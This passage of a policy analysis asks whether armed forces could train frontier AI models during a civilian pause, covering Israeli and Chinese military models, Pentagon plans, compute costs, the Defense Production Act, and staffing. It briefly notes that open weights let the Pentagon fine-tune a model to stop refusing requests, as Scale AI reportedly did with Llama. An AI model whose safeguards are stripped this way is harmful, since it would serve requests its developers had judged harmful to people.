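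Unit 8200 had the missing data because it had recorded millions of Palestinians' phone conversations. People rarely write down everyday speech, so there is little of it on the internet, and even a call about meeting outside a school was useful for training. One source put the total at 100 billion words. A researcher at Human Rights Watch objected that the army was using highly personal information from people who were not suspected of a crime.

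The unit lacked engineers until Israel called up its reserves when the Gaza war began in October 2023. Some of the reservists worked on language models at Google, Meta and Microsoft, and others at AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that trains its own. One security source said they brought knowledge that only a very small group of companies had. Google said that its employees' reserve duty had no connection with the company.

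The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the army had put it into use. Nobody has disclosed the model's size or whether the team built it from scratch or adapted an existing one. Sayedoff's description of gathering the largest possible dataset fits either method.

Even a model built in-house would probably have been far from the frontier. Suppose the 100 billion words came to 200 billion tokens and the model had 70 billion parameters, as Llama 3.3 does. Training it once on all the data would have taken about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example, running for 100 days, would perform about 400 times as much computation as this model needed. The model might still handle a Palestinian dialect better than any commercial product, which was the reason for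 training it.

Israel's use of reservists is the most relevant part of this case to a pause. Israel could move specialists from company laboratories into a military unit within weeks because they already had a legal duty to serve and the country was at war. A country without a large reserve would have to recruit such specialists.

### Chinese military work on Llama and DeepSeek

In November 2024 Reuters described a paper by six Chinese researchers, including some from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues to produce ChatBIT, a tool for collecting and processing intelligence. They reported that it did better than some models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether the tool had entered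 service.

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, told Reuters that 100,000 dialogues were "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. She had a good technical point, because if each dialogue contained 500 tokens, the set would total 50 million, whereas Meta had trained the original model on at least a trillion. The researchers could have trained the model to use military vocabulary and answer in the style they wanted, but almost everything else it had learned came from Meta's training.

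Meta's licence prohibited military use, but this made no practical difference in China because the company could not recall a file that anyone had been able to copy. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. CamoGPT had existed for several months by then.

Chinese armed forces have since had strong domestic models. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen PLA procurement notices that year had mentioned DeepSeek and only one had mentioned a rival model from Alibaba. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's models and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. That figure does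 not measure the quality of the assessments.

Papers, patents and procurement notices show what Chinese institutions want to do and sometimes what they have tried, but they are poor evidence of what the PLA uses in operations. They do show that Chinese military researchers, much like American ones, take the best model they can get from a company and adapt it.

The public examples include only systems that somebody was willing to reveal. The Israeli project became known partly through a lecture by its leader, and ChatBIT through a published paper. The CIA has a tool similar to ChatGPT for analysing public information, and British intelligence agencies are also developing language models, but +972 Magazine gives no details of how they work. Secret systems are probably more specialised than the known ones and may be better, so the public examples cannot rule out that an armed force has secretly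 built its own model.

### What the Pentagon announced in March 2026

In March 2026, after the break with Anthropic, several news summaries said that the Pentagon was developing its own alternatives to Claude. They were based on Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), an interview with Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top AI officer, published on 17 March. It opened by saying that the department was working "to develop alternatives", which could easily be read as a plan to train new models.

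Stanley appeared to describe something more modest. He said that the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs" (large language models) for "government-owned environments", meaning government-controlled computer systems. Bloomberg Government described this as work to install a different model. Stanley also said that technical work had begun and that he expected the models to be ready very soon, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*.

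That timetable is hard to reconcile with the military building its own model. A team could connect an existing model to a classified network and test it in a few months, but training a frontier model from scratch in that time would require starting with a large data centre, trained staff and a finished dataset. Other reporters also understood Stanley to mean commercial models. Heise online expected OpenAI's to be among them, and Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*, named OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok.

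Later events support this reading. The Pentagon signed its May agreements with outside suppliers and then moved its classified work to company models. The March announcement was therefore about hosting and adapting models, and there is no public sign that it led to a Pentagon-trained replacement for Claude.

Stanley described a more ambitious plan two months later, in testimony to a House subcommittee on 14 May. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) proposes an "AI Arsenal" with three levels of computing centre.

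- National centres of more than 100 megawatts would "train the largest, most complex foundational AI models on national scale classified datasets".
- Regional centres of more than 10 megawatts would fine-tune models on local data, such as intercepted speech in a particular dialect.
- Portable units of up to 1 megawatt would run models near the fighting, even without a network connection.

The first level is the clearest public evidence that the Pentagon wants to be able to train large models. The department asked Congress for $29.5 billion for the initiative in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop. But Stanley's statement does not specify whether the models would start from a company's weights, who would train them or who would own the result, so "train" could mean building a model in-house, commissioning one or adapting an existing one.

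He also told the subcommittee that the Pentagon must "leverage – not compete with" commercial innovation, and pointed out that frontier laboratories had raised over $120 billion in 2025. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if companies would go on making general-purpose models and the Pentagon would train them further on classified data. If the companies stopped, the Pentagon could still use a data centre built for that purpose to develop its own models.

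### Letting companies train on secrets

The Pentagon was already discussing one such arrangement in March. Officials were planning secure environments in which companies would train military versions of their models on classified data, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. At the time, models on classified networks could read secret documents to answer a question but could not learn from them permanently.

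Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military* describes a plan to train a copy of a company's model on classified data, in a data centre approved for secret work. The Pentagon would own the data, and company employees would need a security clearance to see it. According to The Decoder, officials wanted to test the method on unclassified data first.

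A model trained this way might recognise patterns in thousands of old battlefield reports that an ordinary search could miss, but it would be difficult to keep secrets separate inside the model. With retrieval, software can check a user's clearance before it opens a document. Training spreads the contents of all the documents through the same weights, so software can't check clearance for each one. An analyst who works on Iraq might then get an answer based on a secret about another country, and nobody could easily tell where it came from.

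Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the AI company Unstructured, warned Fortune (2026) that with an AI assistant that knows all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window." His company works for government clients and has an interest in the problem, but the problem is real. The obvious solution, training a separate model for each group of secrets, would give up part of the benefit of combining them.

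Like Unit 8200's project, the plan is more about specialised knowledge than general ability. Both cases suggest that armed forces currently train models mainly because they have data that companies lack or because they need to work on a closed network.

### Open weights as a fallback

Emil Michael, the under secretary, told Breaking Defense (2026) in May that using open-source models was "a new effort here at the department". CamoGPT had already been running on one for almost two years, so the new step was making open-source models part of the department's official supply.

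In May the department made agreements with companies including Nvidia, which makes AI chips and a family of open models called Nemotron, and the start-up Reflection AI. Nvidia's models were available immediately, and Palantir has used them for American agencies in closed environments, according to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, Reflection was seeking investment at a $25 billion valuation but had not released a model. The department was betting on what Reflection's founders, former Google DeepMind researchers, might produce.

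Michael has described open models from the two companies as an "American alternative" to Chinese ones, according to the Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026). Cyber Command, which carries out the military's cyber operations, has been more open to Chinese models. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said it was building systems that could switch between models, in case operators wanted "an open-source made-in-China model", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. He did not say that the command had used one.

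Anthropic could not have switched off the Pentagon's copies of Claude, but open weights would also have let the department train the model to stop refusing certain requests, as Scale AI did with Llama. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models are also safer because users can inspect them, though his company sells the chips they run on. Anyone can look at an open model's weights, but researchers still have only a limited understanding of how those weights determine its behaviour.

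If civilian developers paused, armed forces would still have every open model released before the pause. They could run these models for as long as they had working chips, connect them to new documents and weapons, and fine-tune them on their own data.

How good this fallback would be depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Anthropic's more recent claim of a six-to-twelve-month lead over leading Chinese developers, who publish many of their best models, suggests a longer lag. Epoch's estimate is based on benchmark scores, which can overstate the ability of a model that its developers have optimised for tests, while Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to emphasise its lead. A reasonable estimate of the lag is three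 months to a year.

A lag of that size would be a minor inconvenience for most military uses. For the displacement argument, it means that a secret programme would start up to a year behind the companies' last models, rather than from nothing, and would then have to overtake them, at least if the pause stopped everyone at the same time.

Armed forces might be able to cover some of that distance without training a new model. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained one of its existing base models further by reinforcement learning, raising the model's score on a difficult mathematics contest for American school students from 16% to 71%. DeepSeek had already published the base model, so a military laboratory with the right staff could have tried the same thing.

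That result seriously challenges the idea that an adapted model can never do much more than the original. But it came early in the use of this method for reasoning, and companies have since applied the method heavily to their own models, so an armed force that downloaded one of today's open models would already have most of the gain. Further improvement would require new training tasks, reliable ways to score the answers and much more computing power than fine-tuning a chatbot on military manuals does.

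The Pentagon and the PLA can download the same open models, so both would have a similar fallback if civilian developers paused. Neither would have to fear that the pause alone had given the other a decisive lead. Each would have more reason to worry about closed models the other had obtained under contract, and about whether the other had enough chips to keep improving its models.

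## The computing power and money a military frontier model would need

A military programme could start with downloaded models, but to go much further it would have to train larger ones itself. AI companies rarely disclose how much computation such training takes, so most of the evidence comes from outside estimates.

### What a frontier training run takes

The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This figure is uncertain because it relies largely on xAI's statements, which were often vague. No comparable public estimate exists for the closed models of 2026. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest run of late 2026 would need 4 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, eight to ten times as much as Grok 4.

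Some of Grok 4's 2025 rivals probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, though it labels that estimate "speculative". A military that knew a company's methods might therefore match a frontier model of mid-2025 with a third of Grok 4's compute.

Rearranging the earlier sum for training compute gives the time a run takes, with utilisation as the share of the chips' speed that the software uses:

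training time = compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do almost 10^15 operations a second with the kind of numbers common in training. For 100,000 of these chips at 40% utilisation, the sum is

5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

That comes to 347 million chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million for Grok 4, which the same cluster would supply in 103 days. If the lower figure is right, xAI either achieved a utilisation of about 57% or ran some of the arithmetic in a faster, less precise format. On either figure, the training would take a cluster of this size between three and five months.

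Such a cluster would draw about 170 megawatts at its peak, including cooling. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 28,000 American homes use in a year. It estimates that the training cost $490 million, assuming each chip rents for about $2 an hour.

The $490 million covers only Grok 4's training. Companies also run many experiments to find out what works, and these took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025, about half of it on research and training and the rest on serving customers. Around $8 billion a year is therefore a better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier than the price of a single training run. A military could skip many of the experiments if it had a company's instructions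 and only wanted to repeat what the company had done, but it would need to run its own to go further.

The largest data centres have grown far beyond 100,000 chips. In November 2026 the biggest was a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that the site cost $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. If the whole site worked on one model, it could repeat Grok 4's training in three weeks, though companies often divide a site among several jobs.

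### The government's own machines

The Pentagon already has supercomputers, but it bought them for other work. Its High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP) runs machines that forecast the weather at sea and simulate ship and aircraft designs, mostly on ordinary processors. The programme bought two systems for the Air Force Research Laboratory with 2025 money. One has 124,800 processor cores but only 48 H100s, and the other has 16 H100s, according to HPCMP's *Two New Supercomputers at AFRL DoD Supercomputing Resource Center*. A navy machine called Blueback has 128 AI chips from AMD, each about as fast as an H100.

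Older machines in HPCMP's *Unclassified Systems* add a little more. Nautilus and Raider, for example, each have 128 of the chips that Nvidia sold before the H100. Adjusted for speed, the main AI chips in all the listed machines are equivalent to about 300 H100s. The programme gives its total capacity as more than 100 petaFLOPS (10^17 operations a second), but that figure is for the more precise arithmetic that simulations need, so the H100 equivalent is a better measure for AI.

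In July 2026 the Naval Postgraduate School in California opened an Nvidia DGX GB300 system, which it called the first in the US military (*NPS Launches First NVIDIA DGX GB300 AI Supercomputer in U.S. Military*, 2026). A standard rack of this system has 72 chips, which together are about as fast as 180 H100s. One rack at the school may therefore have more than half as much AI capacity as all the machines on HPCMP's lists combined.

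The Department of Energy, which designs and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has much larger computers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,000 of the AMD chips that Blueback uses. The department has also announced two machines for Argonne National Laboratory that would use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Equinox was due in 2026 with 10,000 chips, and Solstice would have 100,000, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*.

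The table applies the formula to these machines, again at 40% utilisation. Each Blackwell chip counts as 2.25 H100s.

| Machine | Roughly equal to | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's listed supercomputers together | 300 H100s | 130 years |
| Naval Postgraduate School, if one standard rack | 180 H100s | 220 years |
| El Capitan | 44,000 H100s | 11 months |
| Equinox | 22,500 H100s | 21 months |
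| Solstice, planned | 225,000 H100s | 2 months |
| New Carlisle (Amazon and Anthropic) | 700,000 H100s | 3 weeks |

The Pentagon's known machines are therefore useful for fine-tuning but far too small for frontier training. This assessment excludes classified systems, about which little is public. A classified computer would need about 40,000 H100s to repeat Grok 4's training in a year, and would draw nearly 70 megawatts.

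El Capitan is a more serious possibility. It could match Claude Opus 4's training compute in about 100 days, if that estimate is right and AI software ran efficiently on a machine designed for physics. But the nuclear laboratories would have to put aside the simulations they use, in place of test explosions, to check that old warheads still work. Mission, a successor intended for the same job, should start running at Los Alamos in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

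Solstice would have enough capacity to repeat the largest known training run of 2025, and NVIDIA (2025) lists security among its uses, alongside science and energy. But Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, finds it unclear who is paying for the machine and where it will be located. If Oracle or Nvidia ends up owning it, the government would be a privileged customer but would still have to negotiate for long periods of exclusive use.

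### What the Pentagon spends, and on what

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. That is more than three times the Pentagon's whole 2026 budget for research, development and testing, and about 26 times the three research categories in that budget combined. The Army's three AI research lines total $68 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the four companies' planned spending.

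The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The companies' figure includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and many of the AI chips it covers will serve customers. A military that wanted one frontier model would not need to match the spending of four companies with billions of users. The Pentagon could also pay for frontier training from other parts of the defence budget, if it and Congress were willing to give up something else. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the administration's total defence request for 2027 is $1.5 trillion, about twice what the four companies planned to invest.

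The largest new AI-related request, $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would mostly buy drones. According to Defense One (2026), the office took over from Replicator, which was set up in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones but made slow progress and lacked steady funding. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion would cover "all unmanned efforts", including buying the drones, training people to use them and maintaining them. Although the money appears in the research budget, a large part of it would pay for equipment and its upkeep.

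If Congress approves the request, some of the money may improve the software that lets drones navigate and recognise targets. That software has to run on a small chip with a limited battery, so it has little in common with a frontier model. The Pentagon evidently considers other uses of the money more pressing than a frontier model, since 1% of the request, $546 million, would cover the cost of training Grok 4, as estimated by Epoch AI.

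The requests for computing infrastructure are more relevant. New Carlisle cost about $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing power. At that price, the $4.2 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" would buy the equivalent of 84,000 H100s, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in about six months. The $29.5 billion for the "AI Arsenal" would buy the equivalent of 590,000. A centre of that size could complete a training run of 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the scale the trend suggests for late 2026, in a little over seven months.

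However, Cameron Stanley's plan for the AI Arsenal also includes regional centres and portable units, and the department would want to use much of the capacity to run models rather than train them. The two requests may overlap, and Congress may cut either. Even so, they are large enough that a lack of money can't be the main reason to doubt a military programme. A centre that opened in 2028 would be well behind the companies if they were still developing new models, but it could catch up with their last ones if they had stopped in 2026.

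### The Manhattan Project as a yardstick

People who expect the government to take over frontier AI often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project cost about $2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, which is about what New Carlisle cost.

The economy was much smaller in the 1940s, so a share of national output is a better measure of the effort. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year, or around $125 billion at today's output. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, equal to 3% of American output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Private companies are therefore already investing seven or eight times what a new Manhattan Project would cost at its peak.

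A government programme on that scale would still have more than twice the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. It could probably support one leading laboratory, but it could not replace the rest of the industry, whose purchases pay for new factories and new generations of chips. The Manhattan Project had no commercial supplier to buy from, so much of its budget went on building plants to enrich uranium and make plutonium. A military AI programme could instead order chips from Nvidia or rent existing computers.

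### Building and renting

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants data centres on military land. In a speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters in January 2026, he said a presidential order had directed the department to build them and to work with the Energy Department on the resources they need. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth also wanted to draw on "hundreds of billions of dollars in private capital" and named several companies as possible partners.

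Military bases offer space, guards and sometimes an easier route through planning rules, but they do not supply the chips. If investors pay for a data centre on a base, they will expect customers to fill it, and most of its computers may then serve ordinary businesses. The Pentagon would have more control if it paid for the centre itself or reserved the capacity in advance. It might have to do so during a civilian pause, because investors would be less willing to build for companies that had stopped training models.

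Large AI data centres can be built quickly. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had no working capacity in February 2025 but the equivalent of 280,000 H100 chips by October, according to Epoch AI. The Pentagon has been slower. The Air Force Research Laboratory expected its Flyer supercomputer to arrive in 2024 but did not hold the opening ceremony until 18 June 2026 (Law 2026, *Flyer Supercomputer Ribbon Cutting*). Flyer is also much smaller than Colossus 2. It and its classified twin, Raven, were to reach a combined 14 petaFLOPS.

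The Pentagon could avoid the wait by renting, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. They own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's older site, Colossus 1, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. A deal that size, at $15 billion, would equal more than half of what the Pentagon spends on its three research categories.

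The market for AI chips was tight in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. It also estimated that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Many chips are therefore owned or used by others, but their owners have customers too. A defence ministry would have to outbid those customers and would need a secure site for classified data. It could do the early training on public text in an ordinary data centre and add the classified data later.

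### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work. It also gives him some control over how scarce goods and facilities are distributed. If the president used it on cloud companies, the Pentagon could get computing power before their other customers.

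Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a more drastic use of the Act. A government that directed enough of the country's AI chips to its own project could leave too few for anyone else to train a frontier model. That would come close to banning private frontier development without taking over any company. She thinks a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but notes that lawyers dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

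The Act's priority power excludes employment contracts, so the president could order computing time from Amazon but could not order an engineer to stay at Anthropic. Under the Act's rules, a company may generally refuse an order for something it does not supply. Cloud companies could hardly refuse on that ground, because they already rent out chips. An AI company told to train a new model for the Pentagon would have a better argument, particularly if it had left that business.

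The president can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military could not otherwise get it without significantly disrupting that market. The government also has to pay. The original Act let it requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

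Most of the Defense Production Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. Its main use in frontier AI so far has been a much milder requirement, in President Biden's 2023 executive order, that companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Act would be much less useful under a legal ban than during a voluntary pause. If Congress banned large training runs without an exemption, an older, more general law about defence contracts would be a poor basis for ignoring the ban.

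### If a pause frees the chips

Most of these obstacles exist because AI companies want every chip they can get. In a pause, the companies would no longer need the machines they had been using to train models, and the armed forces could take them over. This is the best reply that supporters of the displacement argument have to doubts about military capacity.

A halt to civilian research would probably free enough computing power for a military programme to train a frontier model. At the end of 2025 the five leading American developers had the equivalent of about 6 million H100s, by Epoch AI's middle estimates. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing for research and half for serving customers. If the others did the same, a halt to research would free about 3 million. A military programme could repeat Grok 4's training in 145 days with a thirtieth of that, or about 100,000 H100s. Some single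 sites are large enough for this, so the programme would not have to link chips in different states.

The companies that held back might also have no say over who used the chips next, because their restraint would not bind the data centre's owner. If Anthropic stopped paying for New Carlisle, Amazon's enormous data centre there would lose its main tenant. The Pentagon, which is already an Amazon customer, would be an attractive replacement.

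However, companies could use the freed chips to serve existing models to more customers, since a pause on training need not affect sales. Demand was growing quickly in 2026, and falling prices would bring in customers who could not afford AI before. The Pentagon would then face competition for the chips, though much less than today. It would face the least competition if the pause also reduced sales, perhaps because customers lost interest once the models stopped improving.

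To overtake the companies within the three years that people sometimes predict, a military programme would need about 475,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation throughout. This assumes that the companies' last models took 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP each, and that a military team would need three times as much again for experiments, making a total of 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP. At $2 an hour each, the chips would cost about $8.3 billion a year, or 4% of the Pentagon's research, development and testing budget for 2026.

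That would only bring the programme level with the companies, unless it found better methods. The allowance for experiments is also a guess. If experiments took nine times as much compute as the final run, the programme would need 1.2 million H100s, at about $21 billion a year. That is a heavy commitment, but a frightened government could make it, and it would be less than a fifth of the peak annual spending on a new Manhattan Project.

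A military could take over the chips only if several conditions held at once. The pause would have to last long enough for data centre owners to look for new tenants. Nobody would give up a lease over a six-week delay like Anthropic's. The data centres would have to stay intact and powered, so a treaty that had inspectors shut them down would rule out a takeover. The owners would have to be legally free to work on frontier models for defence, either through an exemption or because the pause was voluntary. Congress would have to provide several billion dollars a year for years, and the programme would need access to secure sites and to people who know how to use them.

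A long national moratorium that exempted defence could meet all the computing and funding conditions for a military frontier model. The shortage of computing power that now limits the Pentagon would probably ease within months, so it would be a weak reason to expect the programme to fail. But chips wear out, and if companies stopped buying them for training, Nvidia and its suppliers would have less reason to develop faster ones. For perhaps five years, a military programme could use the machines that civilian developers no longer needed. After that, it would have to pay much more of the cost of replacing them.

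## Staff, procurement and secrecy as limits on military AI

The Pentagon could do little with spare data centres without people who know how to train a frontier model. It would also have to hire and equip those people quickly and, if the programme were secret, prevent them from leaking information.

### The Pentagon's own AI staff

The Pentagon does not know how many AI specialists it employs. That was the main finding of *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The department had described the jobs that AI work involves but had not marked them in its personnel databases, so nobody could count the people doing them. It later promised to label the jobs by September 2026 and to finish identifying the workforce by March 2027. In September 2025, all three of GAO's recommendations were still open.

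Although a count of its AI staff is missing, the US Department of Defense already had AI talent that it overlooked, Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues (2021) argued in *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*. But the largest pools of AI talent are in software companies that earn most of their money outside defence, according to RAND's *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*.

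In 2025 the Pentagon cut its civilian workforce by about 10%, or more than 78,000 people, and did not consistently analyse the effects, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). GAO found that the Pentagon approved about 53,200 applications for deferred resignation and, because of a hiring freeze, hired about 59,500 fewer people than in recent years. These figures cover every occupation, so they do not show how many AI specialists left. The CDAO also abolished its chief technology officer post and the associated directorate, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*.

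### Pay, clearances and citizenship

The main federal pay scale is capped at just under $200,000 a year. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) puts pay packages for the most sought-after designers of frontier models at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Very few people get such offers, and they are usually paid over several years. Even so, a $200 million package paid over four years is $50 million a year, about 250 times the top of the federal scale.

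The Pentagon can avoid its own pay scale by hiring a contractor. On contracts that reimburse a company's costs, the law limits how much the company can charge for one employee's pay to about $670,000 in 2025, but agencies can make exceptions for scarce scientists and engineers. Salaries would also be a modest part of the total cost. Five hundred researchers at $2 million each would cost $1 billion a year, compared with $8.3 billion for chips in the earlier estimate.

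Arranging a security clearance takes longer than arranging pay. In 2026 contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, according to official figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site. The background investigation took 97 of those days and the decision afterwards took 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that high-risk investigations fell from 157 days to 60, but that figure excludes the decision stage and the slowest tenth of cases. Among older figures, GAO found that 86% of the clearance-time statistics it checked for one quarter of 2024 were inaccurate, according to *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, a post on another recruitment site.

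People can often start work before their clearance arrives. According to the council's incomplete data, about 80% of the workers the government vets can start after a preliminary decision, though that figure includes people in less sensitive jobs. A new team could spend its first months preparing public text and testing software, since neither task requires access to secrets.

Citizenship is a harder problem, and the usual statistics do not measure it. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a finding by Georgetown's CSET that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That group includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used a sample of authors from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Among those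 working at American institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. Six years later, 87 of the 100 Chinese-educated researchers were still at American institutions, and some may have become citizens since.

The share of non-citizens is therefore unknown, but it is probably high among younger researchers, since non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields, according to Lawfare. The government does not normally give non-citizens security clearances, and can grant them only limited access in rare cases. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that many government sites also require employees to have no close friends or relatives in hostile states, where those people could be threatened. This could exclude even many naturalised US citizens who came from China.

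Rules that restrict access by nationality can be disruptive. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also shut out its foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

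A frightened government might relax its rules on employing foreign citizens in secret work. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project in December 1942. But security officials could object that Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, gave the project's secrets to the Soviet Union.

### Whether researchers would accept the work

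*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a CSET survey of AI professionals at American companies. CSET emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020 and received 160 responses. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. Respondents preferred humanitarian projects and basic research to battlefield work. Of those who gave their citizenship, 81% were American. The sample was drawn from the wider industry rather than from leading researchers.

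RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* reports that most were comfortable with a wide variety of military uses, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force without supervision.

Only 4% of the people CSET contacted replied to its survey, and about 1% of those RAND contacted replied to its own, so neither result is a reliable guide to the views of people who didn't reply. Both surveys also took place before ChatGPT was released. Neither included a question about whether people would join a secret programme to continue work that was banned everywhere else.

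In February 2026 more than 100 Google employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, about military uses of AI, and staff at rival laboratories signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026). The letters show that some staff are opposed, but not how common opposition is, because the signatories were self-selected.

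A military programme could manage without most of the industry. Suppose, using invented figures, that the leading laboratories had 5,000 people with relevant experience. If half were citizens, three-quarters of those citizens were at least neutral about defence work, and two-thirds of that group obtained clearances, 1,250 people would be available. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, credits about 200 people. The total of 1,250 could therefore be several times too high and still leave enough people for one team.

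If the laboratories closed, recruitment would become much easier. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* quotes the policy researcher Dean Ball, who predicts that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Under a legal ban, no start-up would be doing the same work, at least in the United States. Some researchers would go abroad if other countries had not paused, and most non-citizens still could not be recruited under present rules.

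Israel called up reservists to get the people it needed, but the United States could not do the same because it has no comparable reserve of people who build AI models. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned only four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels. The government would have to rely on volunteers, and the people most worried about AI would be the least likely to join. A shortage of staff would therefore probably not stop the programme, but its team might be less cautious than the companies' teams had been.

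### From a budget request to a contract

Suppose a Pentagon official proposed a new frontier training programme in January 2027. The official's agency would include it in its five-year spending plan that spring and summer, as part of its fiscal 2029 budget. The defence secretary's staff and the White House budget office would review the plan in the autumn, and the president would send a request to Congress early in 2028. Congress would normally pass one law to authorise the programme and another to fund it. Fiscal 2029 begins on 1 October 2028, 21 months after the proposal.

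Congress often fails to pass its annual spending bills before the fiscal year starts. It then usually passes a temporary law that continues funding at about the previous year's rate but does not allow new programmes to begin. Once money for a new programme arrives, the agency still has to choose a contractor.

The leading companies release stronger models every three or four months, or five to seven times in those 21 months, so a detailed specification written at the start would describe an obsolete product by the end.

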